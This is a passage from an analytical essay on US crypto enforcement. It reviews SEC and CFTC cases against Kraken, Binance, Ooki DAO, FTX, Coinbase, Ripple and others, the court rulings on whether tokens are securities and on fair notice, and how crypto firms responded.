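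Grewal said in the SEC announcement that Kraken had offered returns "untethered to any economic realities" while keeping the right to pay nothing, and that it had told customers nothing about its finances. Coinbase took this to mean the SEC objected to Kraken's particular design. Coinbase said its own service was fundamentally different because it passed on the network's rewards minus a fee, and it kept the service running. Four months later the SEC sued Coinbase over its staking service as well.

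The questions most important to staking companies remained unanswered. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring list several, including whether customers have invested money if they keep ownership and control of the staked tokens, and whether it matters that some people stake to protect the network rather than to earn a return.

In *Kraken Down*, Peirce (2023) asked whether Kraken could have registered the service even if the SEC was right about the law. Crypto offerings, she wrote, were "not making it through the SEC's registration pipeline". Unlike BlockFi's settlement, which described a route to a lawful product, Kraken's only ended the service. She called a regulator that settles on such a solution "paternalistic and lazy", and a Fortune commentary, *Paternalistic and lazy* (2023), agreed.

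### BitMEX, Binance and Ooki DAO

The CFTC's largest cases had a stronger legal basis because they involved derivatives, which it clearly had authority to regulate. BitMEX, an offshore platform, let customers bet on Bitcoin's price with up to $100 of exposure for each dollar they put down. It claimed to keep Americans out. In October 2020 the CFTC sued the companies behind it and their three founders for serving Americans without registering or checking customers' identities. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against the founders the same day. The companies settled for $100 million in August 2021, and the founders agreed to pay $10 million each the following year.

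The case against Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, was similar but larger. In March 2023 the CFTC sued Binance, its founder Changpeng Zhao and its former compliance chief, alleging that staff had coached valuable American customers to hide their location with software that disguises an internet address, or to open accounts through shell companies. In November 2023 Binance agreed to surrender $1.35 billion in fees and pay an equal penalty, and Zhao agreed to pay $150 million. The deal was part of a wider settlement in which Binance also pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. It is hard to describe either platform as a victim of unclear rules, since both had policies excluding Americans and the CFTC alleged that they had evaded those policies.

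The Ooki DAO case was much more contentious. The company bZeroX had built software that let anyone trade tokens with borrowed money. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose token holders vote online on how to run it. They told users the change would make the project "enforcement-proof".

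On September 22, 2022, the CFTC settled with the company and its founders, Bean and Kistner, for $250,000 and sued the DAO the same day. In the settlement order, the CFTC defined the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted. Members of a for-profit association of this kind can be personally liable for its debts. Bean and Kistner had little reason to contest the definition because they had agreed to pay, but the CFTC then relied on it against the DAO, which had taken no part in the settlement.

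The DAO had no office, officers or postal address, so the CFTC submitted the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online discussion forum. Crypto groups and investment firms asked the court to reject this method, arguing that the CFTC should identify and serve actual people. Judge William Orrick, in San Francisco, had the agency serve Bean and Kistner too, since they were known token holders. He then ruled that the DAO had received proper notice and that the CFTC could sue it as an association. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close.

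Summer Mersinger, one of the CFTC's Republican commissioners, dissented from both cases. Without defending the trading platform, she argued that the agency was making policy through definitions it had never published for comment, and called this "blatant 'regulation by enforcement'". Under the agency's theory, a person who voted once on a trivial matter could be liable while a larger token holder who never voted would not, which would discourage people from helping to run a DAO. She thought the CFTC could have charged the founders with aiding and abetting instead. Her point about method is strong, because the agency had an established way to punish the people most responsible but chose a new theory that reached many others.

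### FTX

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, it was one of the largest crypto exchanges in the world, and neither the SEC nor the CFTC had brought a case against it. FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled.

Part of the explanation is legal. FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and officially excluded Americans, who used a smaller affiliate, FTX US. The CFTC supervised LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought in 2021, but had no power to inspect a spot exchange. Yet Rostin Behnam, the CFTC's chairman, told senators that he and his staff had met FTX's team ten times in 14 months, mainly about its application to offer leveraged derivatives directly to customers without brokers. LedgerX, which had to keep customers' money separate, remained solvent.

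The SEC had less of an excuse under its own reading of the law. If most tokens were securities, FTX US was an unregistered exchange just as Coinbase was. After the collapse, the press reported that SEC staff had been looking into FTX US for months, but the agency's best-known crypto settlement in 2022 was with BlockFi, which had come to it to negotiate. An earlier registration suit might not have exposed the fraud, which took place at the offshore company and in private dealings with Alameda, and contested suits took years. Supervision would have had a better chance of exposing it, but a registration suit leads to supervision only after the company loses or gives in.

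The SEC and CFTC both sued Bankman-Fried on December 13, 2022. In August 2024 the CFTC won a $12.7 billion judgment against FTX, to be paid to its victims through the bankruptcy. The SEC also brought cases that year against an audit firm that had worked for FTX, the parent of a bank that had served it, and an investment adviser that had kept clients' crypto on FTX.

### The exchange suits of 2023

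The SEC nearly doubled its crypto enforcement unit in May 2022, and in the first quarter of 2023 it filed 20 crypto cases, more than in any earlier quarter. Between March and November 2023 it sued five trading platforms, alleging that each operated as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency.

| Platform | Date filed | What else the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Beaxy | March 29 | The founder raised $8 million from a token sale and took at least $900,000 for himself |
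| Bittrex | April 17 | Staff told token issuers to delete public statements that might attract regulators |
| Binance | June 5 | The company misled customers about its controls, mixed their money with that of a Zhao company and let valued Americans use its foreign platform |
| Coinbase | June 6 | The company sold its staking service without registering it |
| Kraken | November 20 | The company mixed customers' money with its own |

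The Coinbase case was the clearest test of the SEC's theory because it involved no allegation of fraud or of mishandling customers' money. Coinbase pointed out that the SEC had reviewed its business description before its shares began trading on Nasdaq in April 2021. The SEC replied that reviewing a company's disclosures does not amount to approving its business.

To win, the SEC had to prove that at least one token on each platform was a security. The Coinbase complaint listed 13, including several of the most heavily traded. The companies that issued them were not defendants and had no right to contest the claim, though their tokens could lose buyers and exchange listings as soon as the SEC filed. The SEC had done something similar in July 2022, when it alleged that nine tokens were securities in an insider trading case against a former Coinbase manager. Caroline Pham, a CFTC commissioner,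 called that case "a striking example of 'regulation by enforcement'".

The two agencies also classified the same token differently. In its March 2023 complaint against Binance, the CFTC described the exchange's dollar-linked token, BUSD, as a commodity. Ten weeks later the SEC alleged that Binance had sold BUSD as a security. Both classifications can be legally correct, but together they gave an exchange no practical help in deciding where to register. In 2025 the SEC's new leaders dropped the Binance, Coinbase and Kraken suits, along with other crypto cases, for what *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) called policy reasons.

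### The dispute over method

In a September 2022 speech, Gensler said that the "vast majority" of the roughly 10,000 tokens on the market were securities, and that the SEC had said so clearly in its report on The DAO, the Munchee order and dozens of cases. "Not liking the message isn't the same thing as not receiving it," he added. John Reed Stark, who had run the SEC's internet enforcement office for 11 years, gave the fullest defence of the campaign in testimony to a House subcommittee. Stark (2024) called the phrase "regulation by enforcement" a falsehood and said the SEC was enforcing the law.

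Stark argued that Congress defined securities broadly so that the law would reach schemes nobody had yet thought of, just as theft laws cover lawnmowers without listing them. Regulators had applied the definition to chinchillas, oyster beds and whiskey warehouse receipts long before tokens. The SEC had heard the same complaints about vagueness when it began policing online fraud in 1998. Stark said those fraud cases helped honest internet businesses by clearing out the worst frauds. He also noted that federal judges had repeatedly rejected crypto companies' claims that they lacked fair notice.

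A ruling that the law was clear enough to warn Kik or Coinbase answers the complaint that companies did not know the law covered them. It does not establish that the SEC would have accepted their registration, and Peirce's main complaint was that some companies could not have complied even if they had known. She said in April 2024 that the agency had left the industry in uncertainty for years, so that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried". Nobody can count the products that cautious companies abandoned, so the SEC can easily discount this harm and the industry can easily exaggerate it.

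Defenders of the SEC reply that the law has no duty to make room for every business model. Separating exchanges from brokers and clearing agencies limits conflicts of interest, so if a platform could not register without splitting itself up, the rules were arguably working as intended. Grewal said in April 2024 that the industry really wanted "a different set of rules than those that apply to everyone else". Stark noted that the SEC can examine a registered broker's books at any time but had no such view into a crypto platform, which left FTX's customers exposed.

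This reply defends a policy choice that the SEC made without inviting public comment on a proposal. The SEC can grant exemptions and adapt its rules, though refusing to do so for crypto may well have been wise. Gensler answered in December 2023 that the SEC did make rules affecting crypto. It had proposed tighter requirements for advisers who hold clients' assets and had reopened comments on a broader definition of "exchange". Both proposals would have extended existing duties to more crypto businesses without changing the parts that platforms said they could not meet, and the SEC had adopted neither when he left.

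Brummer, Yadav and Zaring offer a way to judge these cases regardless of one's view of crypto. They consider enforcement justified when an agency uses it to fill a gap in existing law, respond to a crisis or stop misconduct before it does more damage. They find it more doubtful when an agency uses cases as a substitute for detailed rules, and worse when it does so to avoid the safeguards of public comment. They note that courts have said little about whether these last two uses are lawful. They also warn that an agency may pursue some firms and leave similar ones alone, and that judges who think it has overreached may cut back its authority.

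By that standard, most of the campaign is easy to defend. The fraud cases and the cases against BitMEX and Binance's derivatives business applied settled law to conduct it plainly covered. BlockFi is harder to defend because, although the SEC's reading of the law was mostly orthodox, it improvised the route to compliance in a private negotiation. In Ooki DAO, the CFTC announced a new rule about who is liable for a group's conduct, though it had time to propose the rule publicly first. Enforcement was least suited to the exchange cases, because a judge can decide that a platform must register but cannot rewrite the custody, membership and listing rules it would then have to follow.

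## What the courts decided

Before 2020, almost no judge had examined how the SEC applied securities law to tokens, because most companies settled. Over the next five years, federal judges ruled on whether particular token sales were investment contracts, whether companies had fair notice, and whether the SEC had to write rules before suing.

The weight of each ruling depends partly on when the judge made it. On a motion to dismiss, or a similar early motion, the judge assumes the SEC's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation. At summary judgment, the judge decides on evidence that neither side seriously disputes. The SEC's wins against the big exchanges all came at the early stage, so they showed that its theory could succeed but did not prove that any token on those exchanges met the *Howey* test.

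### Companies that sold their own tokens

The SEC did best against companies that had sold their own tokens. LBRY, a New Hampshire company, built a network for publishing videos and other files, where users could spend its tokens. It never held an initial coin offering, but it kept 400 million tokens for itself and sold some over several years, raising more than $11 million. In November 2022 Judge Paul Barbadoro ruled for the SEC without a trial. LBRY had argued that many customers bought the tokens to use them, but he held that a token with practical uses could still be sold as an investment. He also thought buyers would infer from LBRY's large holding that the company would work hard to raise the price.

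The SEC first sought $22 million from LBRY, then reduced its request to $111,614 because the company had almost no money left. Barbadoro ordered that amount. He did not decide whether the registration rules also applied to people who resold the tokens. LBRY appealed, then dropped the appeal and closed in late 2023.

The case against Ripple, a San Francisco payments company, was much larger. The SEC sued Ripple and two of its executives in December 2020 over the token XRP. On July 13, 2023, Judge Analisa Torres in New York divided Ripple's transactions into three categories.

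Ripple had sold about $728.9 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these sales were investment contracts. Ripple had told the buyers that it would use their money to develop the market for XRP, and some of the contracts restricted resale, a term that would make little sense for a buyer who wanted to use XRP as currency.

Ripple had sold another $757.6 million of XRP on exchanges, where software matches buyers with sellers and neither side knows who the other is. Torres held that these sales were not investment contracts. A buyer had no way of knowing whether the money went to Ripple or to another holder, and Ripple's sales made up less than 1% of XRP trading since 2017. Many buyers surely hoped for a profit, but she was not persuaded they expected it to come from Ripple's work rather than from a general rise in crypto prices.

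Ripple had given the remaining $609 million in XRP to employees as pay and to outside developers. These recipients had paid Ripple no money, so the transfers did not meet the first element of the test.

XRP's price jumped, and Coinbase and Kraken soon let American customers trade the token again. The exchanges read more into the decision than it contained, because Torres had ruled only on Ripple's own transactions and wrote that resales by other holders were not before her. In August 2024 she ordered Ripple to pay about $125 million over the institutional sales, far less than the nearly $2 billion the SEC had requested.

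Her ruling had the odd result that securities law protected hedge funds but not ordinary buyers, even though Congress wrote the registration rules mainly for people who cannot demand information for themselves. The ruling's defenders can answer that the *Howey* test depends on what a promoter led buyers to expect in return for their money, and someone who does not know who is selling can hardly be entrusting money to the seller. Torres also found little evidence that exchange buyers had seen and relied on Ripple's statements.

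Judge Jed Rakoff was then considering whether to dismiss the SEC's fraud suit against Terraform Labs, and the SEC filed a response arguing that the *Ripple* decision was wrong about exchange sales. On July 31, 18 days after Torres ruled, Rakoff allowed the Terraform case to continue and refused to distinguish between buyers by how they had bought. *Howey* "makes no such distinction between purchasers", he wrote in a passage that JD Supra reproduced. In his view, a reasonable buyer would see the same promise of profit in a company's statements whether the coins came from the company or from another holder.

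Shearman's *In Denying Motion To Dismiss In Terraform Cryptocurrency Case* (2023) described the result as continuing uncertainty over how securities law applied to crypto. The two rulings conflict more in their reasoning than on their facts. Terraform had said that money from all purchases of its coins, wherever people bought them, would go back into its blockchain and benefit every holder, so a buyer on an exchange could reasonably believe that the purchase helped fund the project. Ripple's exchange buyers had received no promise as clear. But Rakoff's statement that the manner of sale does not affect a buyer's expectations would apply to companies that had promised much less than Terraform.

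In December 2023, four months before the jury's fraud verdict, Rakoff held at summary judgment that Terraform's tokens were securities.

### Trades between strangers on an exchange

Neither Ripple nor Terraform was an exchange, so these rulings left open whether a platform was handling securities when one customer sold tokens to another. In March 2024 the SEC won its first ruling on that question, a default judgment against a friend of the former Coinbase manager in the insider trading case. The federal judge in Seattle found that the tokens the friend had traded on exchanges were securities. Schwartz (2024), in *New ruling in SEC's Coinbase insider trading lawsuit comes as a blow*, treated the decision as a setback for the whole industry, but it deserves less weight than that because the defendant never appeared and nobody argued the other side.

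Weeks later, in a contested case in New York, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc.*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2024) let most of the SEC's claims proceed. Concessions by both sides had narrowed the dispute. The SEC did not contest that a token by itself is not a security, and it accepted that a trade on Coinbase gave the buyer no promise from the token's issuer. For the purposes of its motion, Coinbase accepted that some customers bought tokens hoping the price would rise, and that some knew what the issuers had said about developing their networks. It also agreed that the case should continue if even one of the 13 listed tokens qualified as a security.

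The remaining question was whether an investment contract requires a contract. Coinbase argued that a buyer must acquire some contractual right to future value, which a stranger selling tokens on an exchange cannot provide. Failla rejected this because the *Howey* definition covers a "transaction or scheme" as well as a contract. She also noted that some buyers of the orange groves in *Howey* had not signed the service agreement. In a case about oil leases three years earlier, she added, the Supreme Court had found it unnecessary to decide whether buyers could legally force the promoter to do the promised work.

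She then looked at what buyers on Coinbase had been told. The SEC alleged that the founders of the Polygon network had told the public they were "working around the clock", and that Solana Labs had said it destroyed some tokens to keep their price healthy. These statements had reached people who bought on exchanges as well as the first investors, and Coinbase had republished some issuers' materials on its site. If development stopped, every holder would lose the chance to profit, so she found that the SEC had adequately alleged a common enterprise. She allowed the claim over Coinbase's staking service to proceed but dismissed the claim that its Wallet app, which customers use to hold their own tokens, made the company an unregistered broker.

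Coinbase warned that without a contract requirement the SEC could claim authority over almost anything people bought hoping it would rise in value. Failla replied that land and collectibles have some value apart from their promoter's efforts, while a token has none without the network that gives people a reason to want it. This distinction is useful but fits some cases poorly. The orange groves in *Howey* were land with a value of their own, and some tokens trade for years after their original developers have left.

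In June 2024 Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was less receptive to the SEC's theory in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Binance Holdings Limited* (2024). She let most of the SEC's 13 claims proceed, including those over Binance's original sale of its own token, BNB; its later sales of BNB; a staking service; BNB Vault, which paid returns on deposited BNB; and its failure to register its platforms. She dismissed the claims over the dollar-linked token BUSD, resales of BNB by people other than Binance, and Simple Earn, which paid interest on tokens that customers lent to Binance.

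The SEC had argued that BNB carried the original investment contract with it, so that each later buyer was buying a security. Jackson thought this confused the token with the arrangement under which Binance had first sold it. If a token remained a security as it passed from person to person for years, she wrote, the market would have "no clear differentiating principle" for telling which tokens were securities. Cahill (2024) presented the decision as rejecting the idea that tokens could "embody" investment contracts and confirming that tokens themselves are not securities. The SEC had already conceded the second point in the Coinbase case. The ruling hurt the agency mainly by requiring it to show what resale buyers had been led to expect, rather than rely on how the token was first sold.

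Judge William Orrick took a position between the two in August 2024, when he let the SEC's case against Kraken continue. He agreed that the tokens were not themselves investment contracts. But he would consider the original sales and marketing when assessing resales if a token's promoters had intended their promises to carry over to later buyers. He gave weight to the SEC's allegation that some promoters still controlled billions of their own tokens and would profit as the networks grew. According to Goodwin's *The Northern District of California Unleashes More Uncertainty in Kraken Decision* (2024), Orrick acknowledged that he was departing somewhat from Jackson.

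The judges' reasoning would lead to different results for later token sales by the storage company in the earlier worked example, though all of them would probably have treated its original fundraising sale as an investment contract. If the company later sold more tokens anonymously through an exchange, securities law would probably not cover those sales under Torres's reasoning but would under Rakoff's. If an early buyer sold 10,000 tokens to a stranger for $3,000, Failla would ask whether the company was still publicly promising to make the network more valuable, and Orrick would ask much the same question. Jackson would want facts about that kind of resale before letting the claim go forward, and the SEC had not given her enough about BNB.

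The judges therefore disagreed about how directly the issuer's promises must reach the buyer. The disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested, but it matters commercially because exchanges trade hundreds of tokens and cannot easily find out what each buyer has read.

### The fair notice defence

Crypto companies repeatedly argued that the SEC had punished them without fair warning. In the SEC's main token cases, courts rejected this defence every time they ruled on it.

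After Kik lost the argument in 2020, LBRY tried a narrower version. It said the SEC had previously gone after initial coin offerings, so a company that had never held one could not have known it was at risk. Barbadoro replied that the SEC was applying a decades-old Supreme Court test in an ordinary way, and that nothing in the case law limited the test to such offerings.

Ripple had a better argument, because its sales began years before the SEC's 2017 report on The DAO and the SEC had sent mixed signals about other tokens. Torres rejected the fair notice defence for the institutional sales because the SEC's earlier cases had also concerned tokens sold under written contracts to raise money. The defence was strongest for Ripple's sales on exchanges, but she did not rule on it there because she had already found those sales lawful.

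In the Terraform case, Rakoff added that whether a company had fair notice depends on what a reasonable person in its industry, rather than the general public, would have understood. This standard makes the defence harder for a company with securities lawyers.

Coinbase's own files counted against it. The company argued that the SEC had changed its position, and pointed to testimony in May 2021 in which Gensler suggested that only Congress could fill the gap in the regulation of crypto exchanges. Failla set this against a longer record. The SEC's report on The DAO had warned that platforms matching buyers and sellers of such tokens might have to register as exchanges, and the SEC's staff had published their list of factors in 2019. Coinbase had meanwhile been studying the same law:

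- In 2016 it published a guide to securities law for tokens, which stated that many would probably meet the first two elements of the *Howey* test.
- Its 2018 listing form asked issuers whether they had made statements about potential profits.
- In 2019 it helped found the Crypto Rating Council, an industry group that scored tokens by how closely they resembled securities, and it used the scores.

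Failla concluded that Coinbase could have reached a different answer from the SEC but could "hardly claim to have lacked notice" that the SEC might sue. Awkwardly, her reasoning means that a company that made a serious effort to analyse the law supplied evidence against its own defence. A careless company would have left less evidence, although the industry standard would still have applied to it.

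In these rulings, the judges considered whether a company could have known that the *Howey* test might apply to it. They did not require the SEC to say in advance how the test would come out for a given token, and the Due Process Clause has probably never required that. No crypto company could find an SEC statement as useful as the FCC guidance that had helped Fox and ABC win their case. In January 2025, Orrick let Kraken keep its fair notice defence for the time being, but the SEC dropped the case before he could rule on it.

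The companies also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it claims extraordinary power over a large part of the economy. Rakoff and Failla both held that crypto was too small to trigger it. Failla contrasted the industry with the energy market and with a student loan programme that would have cancelled about $430 billion of debt. She also found that the SEC was using a power it had long held, so a bigger crypto industry might not have changed her answer. Orrick rejected the major questions argument too. Coinbase pointed out that Congress was considering new crypto laws, but Failla held that judges must apply existing law until Congress changes it.

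### Whether the SEC had to write rules

Judges Failla and Rakoff both rejected the most sweeping legal objection to regulation by enforcement, that the Administrative Procedure Act required the SEC to make a rule before suing. They saw the SEC as applying an existing standard to new facts, which agencies have always been able to do case by case, so their rulings were an ordinary application of *Chenery*.

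Coinbase did better when it challenged the SEC's refusal to make rules. In April 2023, nine months after filing its rulemaking petition, it asked the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, to make the SEC answer. After the SEC denied the petition that December, Coinbase asked the same court to overturn the denial and order the SEC to begin writing rules.

On January 13, 2025, the Third Circuit ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write new rules for crypto, and ordered it to give better reasons. Judge Thomas Ambro wrote for the panel that the agency had answered Coinbase's main complaint, that existing rules did not work for crypto, with a single sentence of disagreement. The SEC had also said that it had other priorities, without describing them in a way the court could review. Ambro declined to order the agency to write rules, because courts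 defer heavily to agencies on how to spend their time and he did not think this case was one of the rare exceptions.

Judge Stephanos Bibas agreed with the result but wrote separately to criticise the SEC much more sharply. He complained that the SEC kept suing crypto companies for breaking the law but would not tell them how to comply, and he considered this "caginess" a serious constitutional problem. He agreed with Coinbase that the exchange and custody rules fitted blockchains badly, and said the agency had not clearly explained which tokens it regarded as securities.

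His opinion is the strongest judicial support for the critics' case, but it is a concurrence, which does not bind other courts. He was also reviewing the SEC's treatment of a petition, not whether Coinbase had broken the law. His complaint and Failla's ruling can both be right, because he objected, like Peirce, that companies had no workable way to comply, while Failla decided only whether Coinbase had been warned.

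In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that broadened the definition of a securities "dealer" to cover more high-volume traders, including some in crypto. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that November, ruling that it went beyond the statute. That loss gives some support to agency officials who say rules are easier to attack than lawsuits.

### Grayscale and DEBT Box

Two of the SEC's most embarrassing defeats had little to do with the *Howey* test. Grayscale, an investment company, wanted to turn its large Bitcoin fund into a product that people could trade on a stock exchange like a share. The SEC refused in June 2022 because it thought the exchange could not adequately detect fraud and manipulation in the Bitcoin market, even though the agency had approved similar products that held Bitcoin futures.

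The federal appeals court in Washington overturned the SEC's refusal on August 29, 2023. Judge Neomi Rao wrote that the two kinds of product were alike in the ways that mattered. Uncontested evidence showed that prices in the futures market and the ordinary Bitcoin market were 99.9% correlated, and both products relied on the same futures exchange to watch for manipulation. The SEC had to explain why that arrangement was adequate for a futures fund but not for Grayscale, and it had not done so. The court did not require the SEC to approve the fund, but the agency did not appeal, and in January 2024 it voted three to two to approve 11 such Bitcoin products. Gensler voted in favour and cited the court's decision.

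In DEBT Box, a fraud case, the SEC alleged that a Utah company had taken about $50 million by selling licences for crypto mining that did not exist. In July 2023 the SEC's lawyers persuaded Judge Robert Shelby to freeze the company's assets without hearing from the defendants. They told him that the defendants were closing bank accounts and moving money overseas. Shelby later found that this was false and that the lawyers had defended it with further misleading statements. One payment they had described as going overseas had stayed in the United States.

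In March 2024 Shelby sanctioned the SEC for a "gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress". He ordered it to pay about $1.8 million for the defendants' legal fees and the court-appointed receiver's costs, and in May he dismissed the case but left the SEC free to refile. His findings concerned how the SEC had obtained one order, not whether DEBT Box was a fraud. The sanction still damaged the agency's credibility, because judges grant emergency freezes largely on trust.

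### Did the SEC keep losing?

The SEC's crypto cases had mixed outcomes, as the next table shows, though the industry and its supporters in Congress often said the agency was losing.

| Case | Ruling | Remedy | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBRY | Nov 2022: token sales broke the registration rules | $111,614 penalty and an injunction | LBRY dropped its appeal and closed |
| Ripple | July 2023: sales under contract were securities sales; exchange sales and non-cash transfers were not | About $125 million penalty and an injunction | Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, so the judgment stands |
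| Terraform | 2023: tokens were securities; April 2024: jury found fraud | $4.55 billion settlement | Over, with no appeal ruling |
| Coinbase | March 2024: most claims could proceed | None | SEC dropped the case in 2025 |
| Binance | June 2024: most claims could proceed, but not those on resales of BNB | None in the SEC's case | SEC dropped the case in 2025 |
| Kraken | Aug 2024: the case could proceed | None | SEC dropped the case in 2025 |
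| Coinbase rulemaking petition | Jan 2025: SEC had not justified its refusal | SEC had to explain again | Back with the SEC a week before Gensler left |
| Grayscale | Aug 2023: SEC had treated similar products differently | Refusal overturned | SEC approved Bitcoin products in January 2024 |
| DEBT Box | March 2024: SEC had misled the court | SEC paid about $1.8 million | Dismissed, with the SEC free to refile |

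The table below sorts rulings by issue. It covers the rulings in this section and the earlier decisions against Telegram and Kik. Some cases appear more than once because the judge decided several issues.

| Issue | For the SEC | Against the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' original or contract sales of tokens | Telegram, Kik, LBRY, Ripple, Terraform, Binance | None |
| Companies' own later sales on exchanges | Terraform, Binance | Ripple |
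| Resales by other holders | Telegram, Coinbase insider trading, Coinbase, Kraken | Binance |
| Staking and lending | Coinbase, Binance (staking and BNB Vault) | Binance (Simple Earn) |
| Other products | None | Binance (BUSD), Coinbase (Wallet) |
| Fair notice | Kik, LBRY, Ripple, Terraform, Coinbase | None |
| Major questions | Terraform, Coinbase, Kraken | None |
| SEC's reasons for its own decisions and rules | None | Grayscale, Coinbase petition, dealer rule |
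| SEC's conduct in court | None | DEBT Box |

By this count the SEC won 22 times and lost nine. That somewhat overstates its success, because several wins only allowed a claim to continue and one came against a defendant who never appeared. Still, the SEC won most of the cases it brought over unregistered tokens, and the claim that it kept losing is true only of the cases in which companies sued it. It lost all three of those, including both appeals court rulings in the table. Judges mostly accepted that the SEC could apply an old statute to tokens, but they were much less willing to accept its explanations for refusing industry requests.

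No appeals court decided whether an anonymous sale or resale of a token on an exchange is an investment contract. In January 2025 Failla paused the Coinbase case and let the company seek an immediate appeal, because trial judges disagreed about whether an investment contract requires some continuing obligation from the issuer. The SEC dropped the suit the next month, before the appeals court in New York had agreed to hear the question. The Ripple appeals were the other obvious chance for a ruling, and they ended without one. The appeals courts also never ruled on staking services, the registration of crypto platforms or fair notice in a token case, so other trial judges remain free to choose between Failla's reasoning and Jackson's.

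Judges are still deciding some of these questions in private lawsuits. Coinbase customers brought a class action in 2021 over 60 tokens, including XRP, that they say were unregistered securities. The Securities Act lets a buyer recover money only from a "seller", a word that courts interpret fairly narrowly. Judge Paul Engelmayer held in *Underwood v. Coinbase Global, Inc* (July 2026) that Coinbase was not the seller when it matched one customer's order with another's, because it never owned the tokens. Those trades made up about 99.97% of the volume. He held that Coinbase was the seller when it filled orders from its own stock, which accounted for at least $178 million of sales.

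The case is going ahead on those sales alone, and Engelmayer has not yet decided whether any of the 60 tokens was a security. If he or an appeals court does, the ruling would concern an exchange selling from its own holdings, and would bear only indirectly on the customer-to-customer trades at the centre of the SEC's suit. Even a ruling that resales are securities transactions would now do little for most private buyers on Coinbase, who could not use this part of the law to recover their money from the exchange. The SEC was the plaintiff best placed to get such a ruling, because its claims did not depend on Coinbase being a seller, but it has withdrawn its suit.

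## How crypto firms responded

A crypto firm that expected charges could settle, register, drop the disputed product, leave the American market, fight in court, or try to change the law and replace the people enforcing it. Many firms did more than one. In 2023, Kraken settled one SEC case and began fighting another.

### Settling and registering

Settling was usually the cheapest option in cash, at a median of $1.29 million under Gensler. For a large firm, losing the product could cost more than the fine. After its staking settlement, Kraken did not offer staking again in most American states until January 2025. Coinbase never stopped offering it, and the SEC dropped its suit in February 2025. In hindsight, Kraken could probably have refused to settle too, but in early 2023 it had little reason to expect new SEC leaders to drop such cases.

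Few firms managed to register. American CryptoFed DAO, a Wyoming organisation, filed in September 2021 to register two tokens, Ducat and Locke. The SEC moved to halt the registration in 2022, according to Luo and colleagues. The agency's staff said the filing lacked audited accounts and contained contradictory statements about whether the tokens were securities, so the case does not show that a competent application would have failed.

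In 2019 Blockstack, a New York software company, got clearance under Regulation A, an exemption that allows smaller public sales with lighter disclosure. The process reportedly took ten months and about $2 million. That was manageable for a company about to raise some $23 million but a heavy burden for most start-ups, and exchanges had no comparable route.

### Dropping a token or leaving the country

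After the SEC sued Ripple in December 2020, Coinbase and several other exchanges stopped offering XRP, according to Fortune (2023), although the SEC had not sued any of them over the token. XRP made up between 5% and 20% of trading on the typical exchange. The Block's *Looking at the effect of potential XRP delistings on exchanges* (2020) estimated that dropping it completely could cut an exchange's revenue by at least 5%. Bitstamp, where XRP made up 18.5% of volume, stopped only its American customers from trading it. The trading firms Jump Trading and Galaxy Digital also pulled out of XRP, according to Crypto Valley Journal.

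XRP kept trading elsewhere after American exchanges dropped it. The data firm Kaiko found that trades against the dollar stayed at about 5% of XRP's volume from early 2021, while trades against the euro and the Mexican peso together grew to nearly 10%. When American exchanges brought XRP back in July 2023, after Torres's ruling, Binance lost almost none of its share. Amberdata, another data firm, inferred that customers had moved to Binance when their own exchange dropped the token, and had stayed there. No judge had found resale of the token unlawful, but American exchanges had given up two and a half years of fees on it and apparently lost some customers for good.

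Leaving the American market did not always prevent a lawsuit. Bittrex, a Seattle exchange, announced on March 31, 2023 that it would close its American business because the regulatory and economic climate made it unviable. The SEC sued 17 days later. The American company filed for bankruptcy in May and agreed in August to pay $24 million. Bittrex had already lost most of its market share to competitors, so the SEC was probably not the only reason it left.

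### Who could afford to fight

Ripple is the best-documented case of a company that litigated to judgment, but the figures for its legal costs all come from its chief executive, Brad Garlinghouse, and they conflict. In September 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that the legal bill had grown to about double the $100 million he had mentioned a year earlier. In 2025, when the SEC dropped its appeal, he put the total at more than $150 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ripple’s Garlinghouse Says SEC Dropped Landmark Crypto Case*. The $125 million penalty was in addition to these legal costs.

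PYMNTS's *Ripple CEO Says Company Considered Folding Before SEC Fight* reports that Ripple considered closing down and handing its XRP to shareholders, which looked easier than facing a government with "infinite power and resources". Ripple could afford to fight because it had raised over $1.3 billion from XRP, according to the SEC's complaint, and still held billions of the tokens. All the XRP in circulation was worth about $35 billion in August 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

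Even the lower figure of $150 million is more than 100 times the median SEC payment under Gensler and more than 13 times what LBRY raised from all its token sales. The median payment is only a rough guide to the size of the firms that settled, because the SEC sometimes reduces penalties for companies that cannot pay, as it did for LBRY. But Munchee, whose order Gensler cited as evidence that the law was clear, had taken in about $60,000, which would not have covered a week of Ripple's defence. So some of the cases the SEC cited as notice to the industry were against companies that had no realistic chance of contesting them.

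### What happened to token prices

In *Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts*, Saggu, Ante and Kopiec measured how a token's price moved after the SEC publicly treated it as a security. They found 117 such announcements between July 2017 and July 2023 and kept the 48 that had daily trading data and did not overlap. They used prices from 150 to 10 days before each announcement to estimate how the token normally moved with Bitcoin, then compared its actual return with the return predicted from Bitcoin's movement.

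Suppose a token usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in Bitcoin. If Bitcoin falls 5% and the token falls 10%, the model predicts a fall of 6%, and the other four percentage points are the abnormal return. The table adds up these abnormal returns, starting on the day of the announcement.

| SEC action | Tokens | First 3 days | First week | First 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All announcements in the sample | 48 | −5.2% | −12.2% | −17.2% |
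| Binance and Coinbase suits, June 2023 | 16 | −6.5% | −22.7% | −18.0% |
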